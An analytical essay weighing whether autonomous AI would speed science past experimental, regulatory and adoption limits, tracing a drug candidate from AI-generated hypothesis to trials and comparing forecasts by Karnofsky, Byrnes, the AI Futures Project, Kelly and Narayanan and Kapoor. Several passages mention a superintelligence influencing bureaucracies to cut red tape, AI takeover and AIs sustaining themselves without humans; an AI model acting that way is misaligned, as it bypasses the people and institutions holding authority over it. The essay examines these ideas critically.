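# Would Autonomous AI Remove the Physical and Institutional Limits on Faster Science?

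## What can slow science down, and what autonomy means

A researcher reads what others have found, forms a hypothesis, tests it, and then has to persuade colleagues (and in medicine also regulators and doctors) that the result holds. AI systems now do a growing share of the reading, coding and analysis. Some forecasters conclude that the pace of science will depend mainly on how independently these systems can work. Others reply that experiments, permissions, checking and adoption take time however independent the AI is. Which view is right depends largely on where the time in a research project goes. A drug candidate is a good case to follow because it passes through every stage.

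### One drug candidate, from question to use

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for research, used its system Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible blindness. According to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), Robin reviewed the literature and hypothesised that a drug might help if it made a layer of cells behind the retina better at engulfing debris. It then assessed candidate molecules, and people tested ten of them in the laboratory. Robin analysed the measurements, identified a molecule that had the hoped-for effect in cell culture, and proposed an experiment on gene activity to find out why, which people also carried out. Robin also used the first results to draw up a second list of candidates. The best performer on that list was ripasudil,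 a drug that doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. The team took two and a half months to go from the first idea for Robin to a submitted paper.

The pace then slowed, and *Nature* did not publish the work until 19 May 2026, a day short of a year after FutureHouse announced it. Ripasudil is still only a candidate treatment for this disease. According to a Nature Asia press release, treatments of this sort would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

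Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a biomedical project into nine tasks, which run from reading to publication. A drug has further to go. With some of the nine tasks merged and the later stages added, the work and the waiting fall roughly like this:

| Stage | Where people work | What they wait for |
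|---|---|---|
| Reading and hypothesis | Comparing papers, choosing an idea | An expert with time to spare |
| Experiment design | Choosing methods, controls and sample sizes | Advice, quotes, a slot on an instrument |
| Permits | Writing the application | An ethics committee or regulator |
| Experiment | Preparing samples, running and repairing equipment | Cells to grow, a disease to progress |
| Analysis and interpretation | Cleaning data, statistics, argument | Usually little |
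| Review and publication | Writing, reviewing, revising | Editors, reviewers, co-authors |
| Clinical trials | Treating and measuring patients | Patients to enrol, effects to appear, a decision to start the next trial |
| Approval and adoption | Assessing the evidence, prescribing | A regulator, then insurers and doctors |

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led into high-impact journals. The projects took 72 months on average, of which "cognitive" tasks took 52. The 52 months may overstate how much time AI could save outside the laboratory, because the study classes eight of its nine tasks as cognitive, including the ethics application and the publication process. Some of that time was therefore spent waiting for journals to respond. In the literature they reviewed, ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, and peer review took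 17 weeks in one study even though a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round.

A published finding comes early in a drug's development. Before a trial in people can begin, the developer must apply to a regulator with toxicity data and a trial plan, according to The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process*. The median length of the clinical development that follows reached ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. For 2011–2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a total of about 10.5 years: 2.3 for phase I, which mainly tests safety; 3.6 for phase II, which looks for signs of benefit; 3.3 for phase III, the large trials on which approval usually rests; and 1.3 for the regulatory process.

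Even after approval, a new drug can fail to reach patients. In the United States, patients never receive almost two out of three prescriptions written for a new drug in its first year on sale, and insurance coverage stays patchy for several years after that, according to a summary in IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications*.

### Four kinds of delay

The waits in that story have different causes, and they would respond to different remedies.

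AI could most obviously reduce the delays caused by a shortage of human thought. Too few people have the time and training to read everything relevant, notice the promising idea, write the code and interpret the data. Google DeepMind (2026), introducing a hypothesis-generating system called Co-Scientist, described the search for such ideas as "a significant bottleneck for progress". A bottleneck is the step or input that sets the pace of a whole process, so speeding up the others helps little. Human thought is also scarce in more routine work. Part of those ten years of clinical development is what the industry calls white space, the idle time between one trial and the next. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer blames late decisions, misaligned resources and teams that are not ready. His company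 sells help with these problems, so it has an interest in this explanation. The gaps grew by three months in the latest figures from the IQVIA Institute.

Some of the delay from physical time and equipment is queueing. DeBardeleben (2026), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that accelerators have finite beam time and laboratories can synthesise only so many materials. More machines would shorten these queues, but they would not shorten irreducible time, which is the time a natural process takes however well the work is planned. For example, one of the researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues had studied the effect of an intervention after three months, a wait that neither a person nor a machine could shorten.

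Research may also have to wait for legal or ethical permission from ethics committees, safety reviewers and drug regulators. These waits can change a great deal even while the rules still require permission. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before October 1992, when a law began funding reviewers through fees from drug companies. In the decade to 2022 the median was 9.9 months, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. A shortage of staff therefore probably caused a good part of what looked like a permission delay.

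The last steps are validation, which means establishing that the evidence supports a claim, and diffusion, the spread of a new method or product into ordinary practice. Validation is far harder in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can often verify a candidate solution immediately and at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Even where checking is easy, people still have work to do. In mathematics, DeBardeleben argues, candidate results now arrive in such numbers that the work of formalising, reviewing and correcting them and adding them to the mathematical record has become the bottleneck.

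Most delays have several causes. According to figures published by Applied Clinical Trials, enrolling patients in a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. A trial needs enough people who have the disease, live near a clinic, qualify under the trial's rules, and consent to take part, and overworked clinic staff have to find and recruit them. An AI that made up for the missing staff would shorten this wait but not end it.

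### Three things called autonomy

In research, autonomy is the ability to carry a task from question to result without human direction at each step. Hebenstreit and colleagues treat it as emerging when two abilities grow together. The first, cognitive autonomy, covers work done through a computer, such as reading, planning, coding and analysis. The second, physical autonomy, covers handling materials, running instruments, and building or repairing equipment.

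People who talk about autonomous AI often also have a third thing in mind, authority, which is the recognised right to decide or permit something. Becoming more skilled does not confer it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff at an ExxonMobil research company, compares AI agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a task and still need approval before doing it. The paper therefore gives an agent one rating for what it can do and another for what the organisation allows it to do. The second rating can be lower than the first but not higher, and how much lower depends mostly on risk. A coding agent's changes to a program are easy to undo, for example, while commands to an industrial chemical process are not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats how much an agent does without its user as the developer's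 design decision, which need not match the agent's capability.

Robin had only the first of these three. It generated the hypotheses, chose the experiments and analysed the data, though people had chosen the disease. It had no physical autonomy, since people carried out every experiment, and no authority over what happens next. A sponsor, an ethics committee and a regulator decide whether patients receive ripasudil in a trial, and they would still decide if Robin were better.

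A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden goes a step further. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers there added large language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve, so that it identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes with minimal human intervention. Eve is a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. It combines cognitive and physical autonomy in a narrow domain. It too lacks authority, which hardly limits its work because research on yeast needs so little permission, but would stop a trial on patients at the start.

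An institution can hand over some authority by letting an agent run low-risk experiments within limits. But DeBardeleben objects that operational control and responsibility are separate, and that giving an agent control does not transfer responsibility. Somebody at the laboratory still answers for what happens. Of the three, authority is the only one that engineers can't supply, however good their machines become.

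### What AI can do unaided at the end of 2026

How autonomously AI can do science depends mostly on whether the work has to leave the computer. In mathematics, where it doesn't, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and in October published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, many of them with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, as DeBardeleben recounts. In AI research, people still set the priorities and often step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.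 In laboratories, robots now run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, but people still repair them, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. King, a pioneer of robot scientists, ranks scientific autonomy on six levels in the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), from an ordinary computational tool at level 0 to open-ended science at level 5. He concludes that a first-rate human scientist still works more broadly, more deeply and with more open-ended independence than any system built so far. People stay involved in large part because of concerns about reliability. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, identifies the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust as today's binding constraint.

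### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that the pace of science will depend on AI autonomy can mean at least three things:

1. Autonomy is needed for a large acceleration.
2. Autonomy shrinks the other limits as well.
3. The other limits are nothing but a lack of autonomy.

Few people dispute that autonomy is needed. If a person has to redirect the work every few hours, that person's working hours limit its pace. Hebenstreit and colleagues, who spend much of their paper on obstacles, still call high autonomy "key to the most radical acceleration of research", and DeBardeleben concedes that reviewing every step would erase much of the advantage of fast agents. But autonomy is not sufficient, because even if the thinking took no time, a project would still take as long as its slowest fixed step. The main disagreement is over the other two statements.

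The claim that autonomy shrinks the other limits is one of degree, and some of the mechanisms are obvious. An AI that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. One that prepares a complete application may spare an ethics committee a round of questions, and one that can repair instruments keeps them running at night. So far the drug industry offers only indirect evidence. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies passed phase I 75% of the time in the latest three-year window, well above comparable programmes without AI, and did about as well as the others in phase II. Over the same period, development across the industry got slower. Neither finding settles much, because the group of AI-enabled programmes was small and most of them used AI to design molecules while people ran the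 trials in the usual way. These programmes show that better drug candidates can reduce the number of wasted trials, but nobody has yet observed how a highly autonomous AI would affect the length of a trial.

A much stronger claim is that the other limits are nothing but a lack of autonomy. On this view, a shortage of instruments is a shortage of workers to build them, a slow committee is short of reviewers, and a long experiment is one that nobody has yet been clever enough to replace. DeBardeleben addresses part of this argument and agrees that capable agents should make it easier to select and validate ideas, because both involve reasoning. But he answers that inference cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, or authority, which has to come from an institution. His answer is more convincing about authority than about measurement, because an AI with enough physical autonomy could build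 the instrument and make the measurement itself, leaving only the part of the wait that cannot be shortened. Guo, Di and colleagues, in their December 2026 survey *Autonomous scientific discovery*, also expect people to stay central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability. Accountability is the hardest of these to recast as a skill that machines have yet to learn.

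## The case that autonomy removes the other limits

The claim that every other limit is really a lack of autonomy grew out of a simpler idea about the supply of minds. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered what would happen if AI could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called such AI PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It might be a single system or a collection, with some AIs writing papers, others checking them for errors, and others managing the work.

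Karnofsky expected PASTA to cause an explosion of progress. He reasoned that invention today depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly, while PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more. Their ideas would then increase the number of researchers, who would produce more ideas.

### The waits that Karnofsky left open

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (October 2021), Karnofsky described what he thought was the weakest part of this story. AI might be able to do only 99% of what progress requires, and the missing 1% could hold back everything else. For example, it might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. People might also distrust an AI too much to let it do work it was capable of. Even an AI that could do everything people do might have to wait for the results of real-world experiments.

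Karnofsky accepted all of this as "about right". He acknowledged that he had not shown how each activity, including waiting for an experiment to finish, could go quickly. He also warned that expert forecasts of advanced AI might not help, because the experts might be forecasting AI that falls slightly short of full automation and would have a much smaller effect.

The wait for an experiment differs from the other limits because it is not work that an AI could take over from people. Even if an AI did every job in a laboratory, the mice in an ageing study would still take about two years to grow old. PASTA as Karnofsky defined it could therefore exist while parts of science stayed slow.

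Karnofsky's answer was that extreme automation might be needed only in a few areas. If AI kept improving computers, solar panels, space probes and the robots used in mining and manufacturing, each would help to produce more of the others, and energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that AI could transform the economy, but a weaker one about science in general, because none of these technologies has to be tested on patients. Karnofsky did mention one possible result that depends on biology, the creation of "digital people", but only if AI found a way to run neuroscience experiments virtually or to learn far faster from real ones.

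### The argument in full

To reach the conclusion that the pace of science depends mainly on autonomy, the fast forecast has to deal with these waits as well as with the work. Nobody defends it in exactly the following form, but this is the strongest version that Karnofsky and later writers support between them:

1. An autonomous AI can do, or direct, every task that people now do in research.
2. Most of the present delay comes from scarce attention, poor organisation and poor tools, which such an AI would put right.
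3. The AI can redesign the work to shorten or avoid whatever delay remains.

The conclusion depends on all of them. If an AI could do every task but most of the delay came from elsewhere, research would become cheaper without becoming much faster. Even if most of the delay came from people, the rest would limit the acceleration. If AI cut the time spent on cognitive tasks in Hebenstreit and colleagues' average project to zero, 20 of its 72 months would remain, so speeding it up more than about 3.6 times would depend entirely on redesigning the experiments.

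### A technology or a newcomer

Even an AI that could do all this would change little if laboratories took decades to adopt it. In Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), Jason Crawford guessed that AI would spread faster than agriculture, which took thousands of years, and industry, which took centuries, but would still take decades.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, replied that the forecast depends on what one compares AI with. People can take decades to adopt a new technology, because they have to work out what it is good for, retrain their staff and rearrange their businesses. A capable, educated and enterprising immigrant who already knows the culture looks for openings without being told where they are, and may be at work within weeks or months. Byrnes thinks that sufficiently advanced AI will be like the immigrant. When he made the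 comparison, he thought no existing AI came close and expected that it would take a new type of learning algorithm. But he thought one such algorithm could be enough for many occupations, since the same evolved brain design serves both farmers and truck drivers.

Byrnes's *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) includes this kind of initiative in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can autonomously do what ambitious human adults do. His examples include founding and running companies, doing research and development, working in teams, and using robots skilfully after a few hours of practice. Such an AGI has physical as well as cognitive autonomy, and could presumably help build the factories that make more of it.

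Byrnes expects AGI to bring economic growth far above 100% a year because it would be both a worker and a product. When the number of workers grows, people eventually find new productive things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, makers expand production and the cost usually falls. With AGI, both would happen at once. The more of it there was, the more uses it would find for itself and the cheaper the next unit would be.

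The comparison with an immigrant is convincing where employers are free to hire the newcomer. A laboratory that can give an AI a research problem in ordinary language has much less to reorganise than a factory that switched from steam to electricity. But immigrants face institutional limits too. One reader objected that plenty of immigrants find odd jobs quickly, while almost none are running an important trading desk at a bank within weeks. A better example for medical research is a foreign-trained surgeon, who cannot operate until a licensing board recognises her qualifications, however skilled she is.

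Byrnes's economic argument does not resolve this difficulty. He assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, though he calls these assumptions "highly dubious". A country under the rule of law still has licensing boards and drug regulators. He also acknowledges that regulation could keep some sectors expensive while AI transforms the rest of the economy.

### Fast adopters, quick learners and red tape

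The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argued the point in more detail in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). That piece is a response to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, much as electricity did.

Part of the evidence in that essay came from about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of them still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed this largely to safety, citing a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project replied that this evidence came from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is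 adopted. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, integrate the software and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion can open a chatbot, and the Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The adopters that matter most to the Project's forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and already use their own latest models.

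Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. Their 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites an American Medical Association survey that counted transcribing dictated notes as AI use. About 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. These figures are now old, and use has very likely grown. But the pace of science depends more on whether an eager adopter can act alone. If one company designs molecules in a week, its rivals have to keep up or lose business, so the fastest adopter sets the pace. Wider use of chatbots by doctors will not speed up a regulator's decision that every company has to wait for.

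The argument about data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example, is more ambitious. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. They argued that driverless cars took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing on real roads. They expected similar limits wherever knowledge requires experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy. The AI Futures Project pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, driverless cars took so long because their AIs learned poorly from each example, and there is no reason to think that future AIs can't learn better than people do.

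A reader of the reply who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected to the example. Steering a motorcycle through a bend involves turning the handlebars away from the bend, and learners do this without instruction and without noticing. They may be reusing abilities that evolution built for balance and movement, which an AI would not have. The objection weakens the comparison with teenagers, but not the general point that nobody has shown the human rate of learning to be the maximum.

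Better learning would reduce the number of experiments, which could save years in fields where researchers try one thing after another. It would do much less to shorten any single experiment. Its benefit is also limited where outcomes vary by chance. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% needs roughly 3,200 patients in each group. An AI might lower that number by selecting patients at higher risk, but each patient's survival provides only limited information. The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible and objects only to the assumption that people have already reached the limit. That is reasonable for forecasting elections, which the two sides were discussing. In a drug trial, however, the limit comes from variation among the patients, which better analysis would not remove.

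The Project's shortest argument is about red tape. It expects that AI companies could use superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". It also expects AI to provide "intellectual and bureaucratic assistance" in converting factories. An AI that drafts a complete application or helps a reviewer read one supplies labour, and extra labour probably did much to speed up American drug reviews after 1992. Influencing what officials decide is a political act, and its success depends on whether the people with authority go along. The Project treats both as things a capable enough AI could do, so it assumes much of what it needs to show about institutions.

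### Is the conclusion true by definition?

If autonomy means the ability to do whatever speeds up science, the forecast that autonomy will remove the other limits is true by definition. An AI that has to wait two months for an ethics committee would not yet count as autonomous enough, so no such delay could be evidence against the forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to making this charge in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They object to OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that this definition describes the state of the world, so testing an AI against it in a laboratory would be a category error. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not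 allow this, in which case no AI could do the whole job, however capable it was.

PASTA could mean AI that automates all the *human* activities in research, or AI that automates *everything* progress requires. The first meaning makes it an ordinary prediction about machines, but such an AI does not guarantee fast science, because mice used in experiments would still have to age. Fast science follows from the second meaning, but the argument is then circular, because whether such an AI is possible is the question in dispute. Karnofsky's 2021 admission amounts to saying that he had argued for the first kind of AI when his conclusion required the second.

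In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both teams agreed that "strong AGI", if developed and deployed within a decade, would not be a normal technology. This follows partly from their definition of strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They disagreed mainly about how it could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and think that building it would require feedback from the real world, which would slow its development. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

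On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that many limits on AI's power are external to AI systems, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. If "external" just means "beyond the reach of a better AI", their claim is also true by definition. They more or less concede this when they write that their thesis seems "almost tautological" to people who share it, and that rival worldviews can each seem that way to their own adherents.

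Defenders of the fast forecast can avoid the charge by choosing a milestone that someone could check without first knowing whether science had sped up. *The term AGI is almost useless* (Toner, 2026) similarly recommends that anyone who predicts a sudden change name the specific milestone that will trigger it and explain why. Byrnes's definition partly meets this standard, because an observer could test whether an AI can run a company or use a robot after a few hours of practice. Autonomy in the ordinary sense also partly meets it, because an AI could be fully autonomous and still have to wait for cells to grow.

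The most concrete proposal comes from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who in January 2026 described a "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. This means AIs that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, make chips, build data centres and eventually discover new science. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Her milestone depends on how widely AI is deployed as well as what it can do, which she considers an advantage because it exposes a real disagreement. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, a prediction that is not circular because it could turn out to be wrong.

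Her milestone would severely test whether AI can replace people, including in physical work, but not whether AI can get their permission, because no people remain in her thought experiment.

### What each premise would need

With the definitions fixed in this way, all three premises are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The premise that AI can do or direct every research task holds only if AI succeeds at rare tasks as well as common ones. Both camps in Asterisk agree that when AI automates only part of a process, something else becomes the bottleneck and the whole process speeds up only modestly. Laboratory work includes many rare tasks. Carroll (2026), who admires laboratory robots, observes in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail* that the leading companies concentrate on the assays that make most sense to scale. A procedure that a scientist will perform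 only a few times is seldom worth the work of automating. General-purpose AI could change this, and Carroll expects it to help set up new procedures from general knowledge. Establishing the premise would require showing that an AI can handle unfamiliar procedures, failed equipment and odd samples without a person stepping in.

Progress on purely cognitive tasks has been faster than either camp predicted. In that joint statement from November 2025, both camps expected that AIs in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts had shown that prediction to be wrong in mathematics.

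The best evidence for the premise that most delay comes from people would be a breakdown of where the time goes in each field. In AI research, two accounts point to different causes of delay. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes how Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, spent months tuning the training of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and then left an autonomous agent to work on it for one night. The agent found improvements he had missed, and he concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever there is an objective measure of success. But according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the leading AI companies are short of computing power for experiments rather than short of researchers. Both accounts can be true, because a training run for GPT-2 is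 now so cheap that human attention is the scarce input, whereas an experiment on a frontier model uses a large share of the available computing power, which is scarce and expensive. Scarce attention therefore explains delay well where trials are cheap and easy to score, and less well as they become more expensive.

The strong claim depends most on the premise that AI can redesign or avoid the remaining delay, which is also the premise with the least direct evidence. Byrnes defends a version of it for materials. He argues that if a profitable product needs a scarce component, people or AGIs will design around it, and he points to the human brain as a powerful computer made from common ingredients. Engineers often make such substitutions. A substitute for an experiment must meet a harder standard, because it has to give the same answer as the slow experiment, and usually the only way to check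 is to run the slow experiment at least a few times. Supporting the premise would require examples of such substitutes in many fields.

The case would also need to explain how autonomous AI would overcome the need for permission, and the AI Futures Project's recent work counts against it here. According to a footnote in *AI 2040* (2026), the Project's economic model has the world economy growing enormously in the 2030s, but more slowly than it otherwise would, because governments have negotiated severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the Project now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Such limits would bind companies before a superintelligence existed, so the Project can still believe that a superintelligence would overcome bureaucratic obstacles afterwards. But its plan relies on governments being able to hold back a technology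 that many powerful organisations want to build quickly.

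## The case that the limits bind however independent the AI is

People who expect experiments, rules and habits to keep slowing science have at least three arguments. Kevin Kelly's is about how we get information from nature, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's is about what societies permit and how organisations change. Nathan DeBardeleben asks what would still be scarce if reasoning cost almost nothing. Evidence against one argument doesn't necessarily weaken the others.

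### Kelly against "thinkism"

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against a popular story about the Singularity in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. The Singularity is the point at which self-improving AI is supposed to make progress too fast to imagine. In the version Kelly quotes, a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding a few hours later. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

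He thought machines might well become smarter than people before 2045, but he objected that the story confuses intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that anyone who thinks well enough about a problem can solve it. He argued that an AI could not learn how cells age by reading every paper ever published, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take what he called calendar time, because nobody can speed up the slow metabolism of a cell. A computer model of the cell might run much faster, but somebody would have to test it against real cells, at the cells' pace.

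Autonomy would affect these obstacles differently. Robots could gather missing data, and an AI with enough physical autonomy could build a collider. Only the time taken by the cell's metabolism could not be shortened. Kelly did not need to separate the obstacles, because any one of them rules out instant results. But he also hoped that AI would "significantly" accelerate discovery, and he gives no way to estimate by how much.

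### What survives the 2013 reply

*Think Twice* (2013), a long response to Kelly, discusses how much data a sufficiently clever mind would need and whether experiments themselves could go faster.

Its best evidence on data is a list of things people could have invented much earlier. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses existed for about two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. Some discoveries are delayed because nobody has had the idea. Robin's suggestion to use an existing glaucoma drug for a disease of the retina was a modest example.

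A second example is less convincing. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. *Think Twice* infers that scientific breakthroughs might also need far less data than we suppose. But the participants had seen Napoleon before, so they only had to match the pixels to a familiar face. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, also relied on prior knowledge. It predicts a new protein's structure without a new experiment because it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out.

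The reply proposes making experiments faster, smaller, more parallel and better chosen. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. It also suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, which gives a quicker answer because the grain has less far to fall. But cells don't divide any sooner in a smaller dish, and 1,536 simultaneous tests take as long as the slowest of them. Parallel testing helps greatly when researchers can list their experiments in advance, but much less under serial dependence, when they must see the result of one experiment before choosing the next.

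The historical case for acceleration is the Second World War, which in the reply's account produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. The author guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. That may be too high, because engineers had working radar and jet engines before the fighting started. Also, none of these inventions required waiting for an organism to grow old. Even if the guess is right, it is evidence for a fourfold acceleration, while the author also imagines minds running ten million times faster than ours. A two-year study of ageing mice would still take two years, even though it would seem to last twenty million years to such a mind.

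The reply makes a good point about ageing. Kelly assumed that extending life would require understanding how cells age, but a treatment might only need to repair damage faster than it accumulates. A cleverer researcher might therefore find an approach that needs ten experiments instead of a thousand. Somebody would still have to find out whether treated people lived longer, and the reply concedes that physical experiments must verify any model.

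Kelly's claim is narrower after this exchange. He cannot infer a slow pace merely from the need to experiment, because the number of experiments a discovery needs depends partly on who chooses them. But a new measurement of a slow process still takes as long as the process. Neither essay estimates how much of science depends on such measurements. Hebenstreit and colleagues' average project included 20 months of experimental work, but that is only a rough upper limit on the time these measurements take, because some of it was human labour.

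### Limits that societies choose

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on people than on nature. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They divide progress into four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of new methods, product innovation, adoption by users, and diffusion, which includes the changes to organisations and laws that make a product useful.

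The essay's most directly relevant claim for science is that experiments on people and organisations face "hard limits" because they place burdens on society. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, allow such experiments to multiply rapidly.

Economic policy shows the difficulty better than drugs do. To learn how a tax reform affects wages, an AI would need a government to enact the reform, and would then have to wait several years while people changed jobs. A government that enacted twenty reforms at once to learn faster would be experimenting with its citizens' livelihoods.

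"Hard" is still an odd word for this limit. Nothing in biology prevents a country from letting drug developers skip a phase of testing. Some people would then take drugs that turned out to be useless or harmful, but a society could decide to accept that. Saying that it "will not" is a forecast about politics, while saying that it "should not" is a moral judgement, and a reader can accept either without the other. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, similarly concludes that their position consists of a prediction that there is no fast path to an AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern set by earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people in the loop and not to skimp on safety.

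Their argument about diffusion relies instead on evidence from technology in use. Some faults appear only then. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, crowded into a parking lot and began honking at one another in the middle of the night. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan therefore describes a loop in which slow adoption also slows innovation, and he adds that "adoption happens at human speed". In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, so these figures are of little help now, but the distinction between trying a tool and reorganising work around it still matters.

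Old technology that everyone knows how to replace is better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. Similarly, Teslo (2026) notes in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that homes are more expensive than ever, even though the technology to build better ones has existed for decades. She expects regulation and clinical trials to hold medicine back "more than ever" in the age of AI. When she said so at a dinner, an employee of an AI company replied that AI would soon be hyperpersuasive and already beat professional debaters on some benchmarks.

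That reply is too hasty, because people who profit from scarce housing will still profit from it after losing an argument. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss it entirely. They predict that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading someone to act *against* their own interests. That doesn't rule out AI persuading a government, perhaps correctly, that faster drug trials are in its citizens' interests.

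Competition is the other weak point, because the most eager adopters may set the pace, as the AI Futures Project argued. *Lab vs. Life* anticipates the same objection, citing the way Uber disregarded taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the newsletter that competition among scientists is already so intense that AI's gains may feed an arms race and produce little of value to society. That could be true of gains in the number of papers published, but it is less persuasive for a laboratory that finds a working drug first.

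The newsletter says many of the limits are beyond the reach of a self-improving AI, but it concedes in a footnote that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### What changed in 2026

By November 2026 the argument had become a programme for reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit that aims to take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They chart opinions by how seriously people take each. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, while those who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to treat today's institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

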